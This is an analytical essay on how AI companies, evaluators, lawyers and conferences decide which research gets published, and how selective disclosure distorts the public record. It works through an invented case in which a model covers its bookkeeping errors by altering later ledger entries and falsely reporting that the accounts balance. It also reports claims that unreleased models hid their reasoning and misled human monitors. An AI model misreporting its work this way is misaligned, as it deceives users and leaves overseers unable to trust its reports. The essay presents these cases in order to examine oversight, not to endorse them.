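# Who decides what AI research is published, and how their decisions shape the public record

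## What a publication decision is and who can make one

Companies that build advanced AI systems also produce much of the evidence about how those systems behave. Their staff run the tests and keep the records, so outsiders depend on the company, or someone inside it, to disclose the results. A publication decision is a choice to publish a finding in full, delay it, redact it (remove specified information), restrict who may read it, or withhold it. A gatekeeper is anyone whose consent is needed for a publication, or who can stop or change it. A transparency regime is the set of laws, contracts and voluntary commitments that determine what a developer must disclose, to whom and when.

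Researchers in biosecurity and computer security faced this problem earlier and have norms for it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, pointed out in its 2021 white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* that AI researchers have had less time to develop norms.

### An invented finding and the people who could stop it

The following case is invented. A company is six weeks from launching a new model. Four of its researchers give the model 1,000 bookkeeping tasks, each of which involves matching a firm's ledger against its bank statements. The model makes a mistake in 100 of them. In 60 of those, it then changes a later entry so that the totals agree, and reports that the accounts balance. The researchers see nothing like this in the other kinds of task they try, and they want to publish their findings.

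The researchers' manager comes first. He can stop the paper without refusing it, by asking for another round of tests or moving two of the four researchers to launch work, so that they run out of time to finish. The research lead, who answers for several teams, decides whether the finding becomes a full paper or two sentences deep in a launch document. A lawyer reads the draft with customers in mind. Some firms already use an earlier model for their accounts, and a paper that gives the date of the discovery also reveals when the company knew about it. Communications staff consider the headline and the week in which it would appear.

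Such powers are common. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who has set review policies himself, wrote in *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers* that many companies in practice had the final say over their researchers' papers, including the right to stop one when it suited them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that technology companies' scientists generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

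If any one of the four people in the invented company can stop the paper, it is published only when all four agree. Suppose each independently approves nine papers in ten. Then about 66% of papers get through (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real reviewers tend to object to the same papers, which raises the figure towards 90%, and they can negotiate over wording instead of refusing. Still, a company where nobody is especially secretive could leave a fair share of its findings unpublished.

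An external evaluator is an organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Suppose one notices the altered ledgers in its own tests. It cannot veto the developer's paper, but if its contract allows, it can publish first, which makes it harder for the developer to stay silent. Often the contract instead lets the developer veto what the evaluator publishes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR had put the same notice on its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The developer's lawyer and communications staff can therefore block both their colleagues' paper and the evaluator's report.

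An editor or a conference committee can accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. A government can forbid publication on security grounds or compel the company to disclose something, which is more plausible for a finding about bookkeeping. Other gatekeepers can also push for openness. In a list of hypothetical problems, Partnership on AI describes a team that thinks its training data is too risky to publish and loses its place at a conference that requires all data to be public.

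### The five outcomes

Full publication would include the test tasks, the error rates and sample transcripts. Delay would hold the paper until after the launch, or until engineers had corrected the behaviour; a fixed delay is called an embargo. Redaction would remove some details, such as the prompts that most reliably trigger the false entries. Under restricted access, also called managed access, the company would publish a summary and give the full results only to vetted readers. If the company withheld the finding, it would keep the paper on its own servers and publish nothing.

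These outcomes overlap. Partnership on AI distinguishes between delaying publication until safeguards are in place, until an event such as a rival group's similar paper, and until a date announced in advance. Outsiders can hold a company to its plan only if it has announced a date. They cannot tell an open-ended delay from withholding while it lasts. Researchers can also release work in stages, starting with weaker versions, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

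The middle options also have drawbacks. During a delay, a competitor may launch a similar system before anyone has safeguards ready. Redaction can fail if the authors misjudge which parts are harmless and a reader reconstructs the rest. Researchers who wait may also lose credit for the discovery, so Partnership on AI suggests a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the paper that reveals none of its text but lets anyone confirm later that the paper existed when the hash was made. A public hash would, however, reveal that there is an unpublished paper, which a company might not like.

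### What there is to publish

A gatekeeper who blocks one document may let the same finding through in another. Partnership on AI for this reason used "publication" broadly, to take in blog posts, preprints and open-source code as well as journal articles. For AI companies the main outputs are these:

| Output | Who produces it, and when | The bookkeeping finding would appear as |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The researchers, once they have consent | Method, numbers and examples that others can check |
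| System card | The developer, usually at a model's release | A short passage among many test results |
| Risk report | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | One piece of evidence about how much risk the model poses |
| Incident report | The developer or an affected party, after something goes wrong | Nothing, unless a real customer's accounts suffer |
| Evaluator's report | The external evaluator, within its contract | Independent confirmation, if the evaluator looked |
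| The model itself | The developer, at launch | Behaviour that users may stumble on |

The choice of document changes what a reader can do with the finding. Another laboratory could use the paper to repeat the 1,000 tasks on a rival's model. A sentence in a system card saying that the model "occasionally misreports its progress in financial tasks" would be true, but it would not give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

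### Releasing a model and publishing research about it

The company could launch the model and say nothing about the ledgers, or publish the finding about a model it never sells. Partnership on AI treats the insights, data, trained model, code and user interface as separate things that their makers can release to different degrees. The risks also differ. Code that trains a model on a single graphics processor is much less useful to a malicious actor than code that scales easily to hundreds.

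The decision to launch a model and the decision to publish a finding about it still affect each other. A system card usually comes out with the model, so a finding that arrives a week after the launch date may miss the document where most people would have looked for it. A bad enough finding can postpone the launch. A bad headline also does the company more harm when a launch is near. Once customers have the model, they may discover the false entries themselves, so the company gains less by staying silent.

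Nobody outside the company can make that discovery about an unreleased model. In November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe systems that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept internal, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of the models had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and testers had at times been unable to control them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The public thus heard of these test results from anonymous employees and could not check them against the models or the test records. Holding a model back may well be the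 cautious decision, but it makes the decision about publishing the findings matter more.

The law can link publishing a paper to releasing a model. *Position: EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* (2025) examines how ordinary scientific publication can trigger the European Union's main AI law. Researchers who share a trained model so that others can check their paper may see this as publishing, while a regulator may see it as releasing a model.

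### Four grounds for withholding

Companies usually withhold a finding because they think publishing it could be dangerous, help competitors, damage their reputation or create legal risk. All four reasons apply to some degree in the bookkeeping case. An embezzler could use the prompts that set off the false entries. An explanation of what caused the entries might show rivals how the company trains its models. News coverage would hurt sales, and the date on the paper would help a customer who sues.

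Outsiders can easily underestimate competition as a reason for withholding research. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the internal designs of models as among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. It also reports that when Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access close to an employee's, it kept "model architectures" off the list of things its staff should share with them.

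Outsiders see no paper, whatever the company's reason for withholding it. If the company gives a reason, it has a strong incentive to choose the one that makes it look best, so it may cite danger when the real reason is embarrassment. One of Partnership on AI's hypothetical cases is a firm that defends a restrictive release policy as responsible conduct when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. Vague wording can also leave the reason unclear, even when nobody means to mislead. According to the notice on METR's report, OpenAI had the power of approval because METR had received "sensitive information", a phrase that could cover a design secret, a dangerous detail or an awkward result.

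Leaked files may not settle the matter either. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four staff members of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave the US Congress internal documents about children's safety on its apps and virtual-reality devices. The four alleged that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children, to avoid regulatory trouble. Meta answered that it would have made any such deletions to protect the privacy of minors. Either account would explain the missing data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat the case as suppression and see such leaks as signs of a much larger volume of hidden research. The allegations are serious evidence about Meta, but weaker evidence of that larger volume, because nobody outside the companies knows how much research they do or how the leaked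 part compares with the rest.

There may be no single reason a paper was stopped. For example, a lawyer and the communications staff might object for different reasons, and a research lead who would have overruled either one alone might give in to both. Some papers also deserve to be stopped, so a paper's absence may only mean it was bad. Ng wrote that he had pulled papers he co-authored because he felt they were not up to standard.

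How a company treats flattering results is probably better evidence of why it withholds research than the reason it gives. A company that withholds results because they are dangerous should also withhold evidence that its model is unusually good at something dangerous, even when publishing it would help sales. If the company publishes flattering results like these and withholds only failures, danger is a poor explanation for what it withholds.

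### Why journals and conferences are weak gatekeepers

A journal editor has real power over what people read when the journal's acceptance is the only way into the scientific record. In AI, a paper is usually public before an editor decides on it. Once the company consents, the four researchers can post their paper on its website the same afternoon. They can also send it to arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers circulated before peer review. arXiv relies on hundreds of volunteer moderators. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of their work, says that a moderator who finds a submission acceptable does nothing and the paper goes up.

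arXiv's checks have grown stricter in response to a large volume of machine-written text. The physics magazine CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension from arXiv, and that rejection rates have climbed. In computer science, arXiv also takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, though The Decoder notes that this change doesn't affect regular research papers. The bookkeeping paper could therefore go on arXiv before any journal or conference accepted it, but an essay by the same researchers on why companies should publish such findings would need to be accepted first.

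These rules screen submissions for quality and type but do little to enforce anyone's internal approvals. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that members of research collaborations had several times posted manuscripts without clearing them internally. With very large teams, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration. A company that wants to stop its researchers from posting has to rely on its own power as their employer.

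DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its model R1 and a preprint about it in January 2025. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. By then users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had trained the model on and said more about its safety. The supplementary material gave the cost of the R1 training stage, about $294,000, for the first time. DeepSeek still did not publish the training data. Peer review improved the public record eight months after the model's release, and the referees had no part in deciding whether to release it.

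Conferences still have some power over researchers because careers depend on publication. In a white paper, Partnership on AI observed that formal publication still leads to jobs, tenure, grants and prestige. A rejection therefore hurts a doctoral student's career but matters little to a company with a product to launch. The white paper recommended that conferences and journals set up a separate risk review by experts from several disciplines, who would look for ways to publish a hazardous paper with parts redacted, in stages, or with the code open only to vetted people.

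NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, runs a more modest ethics review today. Its ethics reviewers mainly see papers that the programme committee has flagged, and NeurIPS (2026) asked each reviewer to take up to five. They advise the committee on risks and harms and recommend changes. Only the ordinary reviewers and chairs decide on acceptance, except that in rare cases the committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics. In past cases of this kind, it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The conference does not publicly label flagged submissions, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether anyone else sees the ethics review.

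An ethics reviewer could suggest leaving the most effective prompts out of the bookkeeping paper, but she could not take down a preprint that already contains them. If the company never submits the paper, she will not hear of it.

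## How AI companies review their own researchers' work

A company's own review starts long before a paper reaches a conference, sometimes before anyone has written a draft or collected any data.

### From research idea to release

Much of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from leaks and former employees. The strongest evidence concerns Google. In December 2020, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described internal web pages in which Google told its researchers how to handle papers on "sensitive topics". They also learned the contents of emails between authors and reviewers. On its public website, Google said that its scientists had "substantial" freedom.

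Seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, anonymously described its rules to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Two former Meta researchers gave a US Senate subcommittee written testimony under their own names, in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) and *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025). At OpenAI, anonymous sources passed on internal messages whose writers we can name.

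Here is the path that these accounts suggest, from idea to release:

| Stage | Who steps in | What they look for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | Legal, policy and public relations staff | Subjects on a list of sensitive topics | Google's internal pages, 2020 |
| Planning the study | A lawyer assigned to the researcher | Answers that could create legal risk | Named testimony about Meta |
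| Writing the draft | The company's standard reviewers | Trade secrets and similar problems | Eight current and former Google employees, 2020 |
| Finishing the draft | A senior manager | Tone | Google emails, 2020 |
| Releasing the paper | Several approvers, who may impose a wait | Value to competitors | Anonymous DeepMind scientists, 2025 |

Nobody has shown that any one company uses all five stages, and Anthropic, which these accounts don't cover, may review research quite differently. The accounts don't describe an independent body that hears appeals. Researchers who disagreed with a reviewer bargained over wording by email, complained, or left.

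### Google's sensitive topics

Three Google employees told Dave and Dastin that the policy began in June 2020. It required researchers to consult lawyers, policy staff and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, in addition to the standard check for trade secrets. The dozens of subjects listed included the oil industry, China, COVID-19, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Google's stated reason was that seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

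That is a reasonable concern for a large company. The emails and drafts give some idea of how reviewers used their power. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

One paper was about the kind of AI that picks videos for YouTube users. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. In their draft, they had raised concerns that such systems can spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and polarise politics. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". These statements may both be true, but they make different claims, and a reader of the published paper would not guess that the draft had contained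 a warning.

The evidence is thinner for a paper about foreign-language software. According to a single source, its authors softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to.

Google comes out better in the remaining case. Researchers had found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Clearing the paper took more than 100 emails. The researchers cut a passage on how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but they still published the embarrassing finding. The cut could reflect a fair objection to computer scientists offering legal opinions in a technical paper, or a wish to avoid giving plaintiffs a company document to quote.

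The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper became public in the same month. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team on AI ethics. Gebru's paper claimed that AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised groups. She said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a Google senior vice president, objected that the paper dwelled on harms and left out the work under way to reduce them. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

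Any academic referee might raise Dean's objection, but would normally ask the authors to discuss the missing work and then look at the paper again. If Gebru's account of the order is right, Google went much further than the objection required. Mitchell said that a company has a serious problem of censorship when it stops researchers from publishing for reasons "not in line with high-quality peer review". Three other staff researchers shared her concern that Google was starting to interfere with studies of harm.

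Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Dean had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and that Google was improving its review because too many checks can become cumbersome. The 200 papers show that Google had not shut down the subject, but not how many papers it stopped or whether review changed the ones it published.

### DeepMind's six-month wait

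In 2020 the complaint was mostly about reputation. By April 2025, when the Financial Times published its account of DeepMind, competition had become the main reason for holding papers back. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says management imposed a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives the figure as "up to six months" and says some papers were barred altogether. Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). All three articles retell the Financial Times report, so they add detail but no independent confirmation.

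Google had a real grievance behind the policy, because OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a current DeepMind researcher told the newspaper. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, made the case against the policy to The Next Web. She doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. Her company builds AI tools for science and benefits from other people's open research, but biologists would also lose if DeepMind released such systems less readily.

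A fixed six-month embargo is one of the less harmful ways to protect a trade secret, because it delays rivals but the paper is eventually published. A more serious allegation is that DeepMind held back papers because of what they showed. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said these included papers in which Google's own models performed worse and papers that exposed weaknesses in models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

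A company has an obvious reason to hold back results that make its own product look bad. Google's reason for holding back a rival's weaknesses is less clear, because publishing them could have embarrassed a competitor. Perhaps DeepMind feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing weaknesses in Google's models. Both companies would then be better off keeping quiet about each other, and the public would lose criticism that is hard to replace, since few outsiders have the staff and computing power to test a leading model as thoroughly as another leading laboratory can. A more innocent explanation is that DeepMind may have been following the normal practice of reporting an exploitable weakness to the maker before publishing, so that the maker can repair it. In that case the papers should have appeared once the repairs were done, and finding out whether they did would tell us a lot about which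 explanation is right.

### OpenAI's economists

A reporting line can influence what researchers publish even if nobody rejects a paper. OpenAI's economic research team, whose work includes studying what AI does to jobs, was once in a group under Miles Brundage. He left in October 2024, writing that OpenAI's work was now "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on the topics he cared about. The team then moved to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, Fortune (2024) reported. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made his name in political damage control.

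In December 2025, WIRED published allegations from four sources that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that at least two members of the team had quit over it, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and later joined METR, the evaluator whose reports OpenAI's lawyers had to approve. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

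OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica (2025). In an internal memo, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", in Landymore's account. This may be a sensible request from a company that is itself causing the changes its economists study. But solving unemployment takes much longer than publishing a finding about it, so a finding that had to wait for a solution could be delayed indefinitely. Kwon's quoted words don't require researchers to wait, but someone deciding what to work on next might still conclude that they must.

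The sources did not describe a particular finished paper that OpenAI refused to release, so the allegation is harder to test than the one about Google's recommendation paper. A finding the team did publish under Chatterji, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, helps show what could be left out. An hour is an eighth of an eight-hour day, so an employer could use it to get more done or to do the same work with about an eighth fewer people. The time saved may therefore lead to job losses later, and a company that published only the time savings would be telling the truth but leaving out what most workers want to know.

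OpenAI has since opened its economic research to more outsiders. It lists three part-time economists in residence, three visiting graduate students and an "Economic Research Exchange" that supports 14 projects by academics at universities such as Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley. OpenAI calls this "bold, independent inquiry". Professors with permanent jobs elsewhere risk little by complaining publicly, which should make it harder to suppress a result. The outsiders' independence depends on their agreements with OpenAI. A right of comment would let OpenAI see a draft and ask for changes, while a right of approval would let it stop the paper.

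A company's leaders can also press a researcher outside any review process. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Helen Toner, then a member of the board that oversaw him, about a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised OpenAI. An employee who wrote such a paper would probably expect at least as much pressure.

### Lawyers who decide what a company knows

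Public relations staff worry about what the public will learn from research. Lawyers also have reason to worry about research that stays inside the company, because a firm that knows about a harm may have a legal duty to act on it. The 2025 testimony about Meta is an example of what this worry can lead to.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave Congress internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers. According to Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, the company responded by tightening its control over research. Researchers on sensitive subjects such as safety and young people now needed a "legal partner" to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. He alleged that Meta controlled which questions they asked, stopped studies midway, softened conclusions and had recordings and notes destroyed.

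Savage, who led research on children's safety in virtual reality, described the same arrangement on a different team. Her legal counterpart told her what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they ever became public. By her account, the rules had grown so strict by early 2023 that she could not have published her reports from a year earlier. She told the senators she wished she could say what percentage of children using virtual reality came to harm, but she couldn't because Meta had not let her do the research.

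She also explained that if Meta acknowledged that children below the permitted age were using its headsets, US children's privacy law would require it to remove them, and its user numbers would fall. This gives the company's lawyers an incentive to make sure nobody counts these children.

In Sattizahn's survey, 44% of virtual-reality users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. Among those who reported harm, 47% of women and 23% of men said it had caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn said Meta then removed the questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to have, so his research no longer produced such results for the company to suppress.

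AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported that six researchers in all had made allegations, two more than in the account by Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They said the lawyers wanted "plausible deniability". TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality* includes Meta's denial. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the examples were cherry-picked "to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division.

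The witnesses are plainly hostile to Meta, but they gave their names, described their own work and risked prosecution if they lied to Congress. Lever's figure is evidence that Meta didn't ban such research outright. It is little evidence against what Sattizahn and Savage alleged, because a study would still count as approved after a lawyer cut its question about emotional harm. Meta could answer them better by showing the researchers' original proposals beside the versions it approved. A group of senators asked for something close to this eight days after the hearing, when they demanded Meta's internal research and its procedures for reviewing research proposals, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025).

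None of this research concerned the behaviour of an AI model, but the legal incentive would be much the same for research that did. In the invented case of the altered ledgers, a lawyer who acted early enough could ask the team not to run the 1,000 tasks instead of stopping the paper later.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

A company can also publish a great deal and still withhold what readers need to judge it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted on GitHub 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

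Mathematics is the field best suited to this kind of release, because a reader can verify a proof by following every step, without knowing who or what wrote it. For some results, OpenAI also supplied versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The reader then only has to check that the statement in Lean is the theorem that the manuscript claims to prove.

| What a reader may want to know | What OpenAI released | What the reader can do |
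|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Every manuscript, and Lean versions of some | Run the Lean files and read the others line by line |
| How did the model find it? | Shortened reasoning for 10 of the 372 families | Read the summaries |
| How often does the model fail? | The approximate number of problems it tried | Very little without a list of the failures |
| How much computing did it need? | An average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Take the average on trust |
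| Would it work again? | No model, and at most part of the prompts | Wait for OpenAI to release the model |

Estimates differ on how much of the work a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, came with proof code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at 42% of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI had added more code by then or because the two articles counted differently. By either estimate, more than half of the main results needed a human reader.

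On 7 October, within a day of releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the three came from the part of the collection without Lean proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own area, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according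 to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Claims about the model are much harder to check than the proofs. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't show that the model solves about 9% of such problems, because a family is not the same as a problem and OpenAI left out results it found less interesting. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results. Engadget also noted that OpenAI had kept back its prompts and the computing time for each problem. At least one line of a prompt did become public, because thezvi quotes an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

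OpenAI had earlier been more open about failure. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that outside mathematicians had chosen, and shared its attempts (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Because outsiders had chosen the problems, readers could see if a proof was missing or broken. That summer OpenAI chose ten of its own successes for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that it had not said how many attempts had failed. The October release falls between these two, since it gives a total but no list.

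OpenAI set up an advisory group of nine mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI doesn't pay them, and they may criticise it in public, but they have no say over how fast it pursues its mathematical research, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. The group also objected to companies testing closed models on advanced mathematics at all. OpenAI followed some of the advice. The mathematicians can't stop a release, but unlike a company lawyer, they can criticise it publicly.

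Google's reviewers and authors exchanged more than 100 emails over one unwelcome finding in its paper on leaked training data, whereas OpenAI published hundreds of flattering findings. According to Fakti, a company representative said that about half of OpenAI's had not been fully verified. This contrast doesn't prove a double standard, because the companies and fields are different, and mathematicians often post papers before anyone has reviewed them. OpenAI also labelled the manuscripts "raw research data", warned of possible errors and promised to keep earlier versions public when it made corrections.

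### Telling quality control from suppression

Companies have good reasons to review papers. Reviewers catch mistakes, protect customers' data and stop authors from claiming more than they have found. But a manager who wants to suppress a finding will probably give the same reasons.

In the ledger example, a reviewer says that the 1,000 bookkeeping tasks are too similar and makes a fair request for 500 more from other kinds of business. The researchers run the new tasks, the model alters the accounts just as often, and the reviewer approves the paper. This looks like quality control, even though it took the researchers another month. But if he kept raising new objections, or if in the same month he approved a paper that praised the model's accuracy based on 200 very similar tasks, his standard would clearly depend on the result, though each request might look reasonable by itself.

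Outsiders therefore need to see a paper's history. Drafts with reviewers' comments are the most useful evidence, because they show whether a reviewer asked for better support or only for a nicer tone. By this test, the instruction about Google's recommendation paper and the order Gebru described look bad, while Dean's criticism of Gebru's paper looks better. A reviewer's reason is also more credible if the reviewer wrote it down before any dispute began, since people can come up with a respectable reason afterwards.

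A company's total of approved papers, such as Google's 200 or Meta's 180, shows very little about how it treats unwelcome findings. Its refusals are more informative. A company might, for example, approve 45 of 50 drafts with welcome findings but only 30 of 50 with unwelcome ones. The unwelcome papers might simply have been worse. To find out, the company could show the 25 refused drafts to outside experts in confidence. If the experts would also have refused most of them, the company's reviewers were probably doing their job. If the experts would have accepted most of the 20 unwelcome papers, it would be hard to call the process quality control.

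A check like this would protect trade secrets, and a company with a good record would benefit from it. But it would miss the kind of control Savage described, because a study that never began leaves no draft. To catch that, the records would have to start with the researchers' first proposals, including the questions that lawyers crossed out.

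## What selective disclosure does to the public record

A company discloses selectively when it publishes some findings and withholds others depending on what they show. Whether this misleads readers depends on what they infer when results are missing. If they assumed the worst whenever a company reported nothing, it would gain nothing by hiding a bad result. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when readers should make that assumption and when they can't. Researchers could later measure the damage in drug trials because a regulator held all the results, including those never published in a journal. Nobody holds a complete set of results for AI, so the evidence there is less direct.

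### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists call the unraveling argument in 1981. Suppose five companies have each run the same safety test on a model, and each model earned a different grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Everyone knows that all five ran the test. A company can publish its grade at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie, because readers can check.

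If five companies had grades from 1 to 5 and all stayed silent, readers who knew the range but not which company had which grade would assume each was average, a 3. That would underrate the company with the 5, so it publishes. The remaining four average 2.5, so the company with the 4 publishes too. The average then falls to 2, which gives the company with the 3 a reason to publish, and then to 1.5, which gives the company with the 2 a reason. Only the company with the 1 is left, and readers can infer its grade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the same reasoning and calls it "compelling and intuitive".

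The argument holds for AI companies only if readers know that the test took place, publication is free, readers can check the results, and readers actually draw the inference. If any of these conditions is missing, a company can hide bad results and get away with it. If all of them were met, sceptical readers would be enough, and there would be little need to force companies to publish.

### When readers don't know whether there was a test

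Company managers often have information, such as a forecast of the year's earnings, that would move the share price without helping a competitor. The accounting theorist Dye asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why managers are reluctant to publish it. In his model, investors can't be sure that managers have any information, so a manager who stays silent may be withholding bad news or may have nothing to disclose.

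Suppose the quality v of a company's model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company has evidence of v with probability q, and if it has none, it can't prove that. It publishes its evidence if it has any and v is above some threshold t. Otherwise it stays silent.

A silent company is then one of two kinds. With probability 1 − q it has no evidence, and its average quality is 1/2. With probability q·t it has evidence but the result is below t, and its average quality is t/2. A reader who sees only silence should estimate the company's quality at the weighted average:

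[(1 − q)·(1/2) + q·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

A company whose result is exactly t gains nothing by publishing and loses nothing, so t must equal this estimate. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms gives

q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 simplifies to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). For q = 0.5, the square root is about 0.71, so t is 0.71/1.71, or about 0.41. For q = 0.9, the square root is about 0.32, so t is 0.32/1.32, or about 0.24. Because every value of v is equally likely, the company withholds a share t of its findings.

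| Chance that the company has evidence (q) | Findings it withholds (t) | Silences that hide a finding | Average quality in published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 5% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% | 0.55 |

For AI, q is best read as how likely outsiders think it is that the company ran a particular test. Everyone expects a new model to have a score on the famous benchmarks, so q is close to 1 and readers notice a missing score. But outsiders had no reason to expect the invented bookkeeping test, in which four researchers gave the model 1,000 ledgers. If they put the chance that the company ran such a test at one in ten, the company can hide almost every below-average result, because nearly all silent companies have no result to hide.

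The true average quality is 0.5 in every row, so a reader who averages the published findings will be too optimistic, and by a lot when q is low. A careful reader will be right on average but still unfair to some companies. At q = 0.5, a company that never ran the test gets an estimate of 0.41 instead of 0.5, because readers can't tell it from companies that are hiding their results.

It follows that outsiders can get more findings out of a company just by learning which tests it has run. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows this in a later model, where the threshold falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Trial registries in medicine serve this purpose by having researchers register trials before they start. But even when outsiders are 99% sure that there was a test, the company still withholds 9% of its findings.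 The model also takes q as given, while a real company can lower it by not running the test. Two former researchers accused Meta's lawyers of arranging roughly that.

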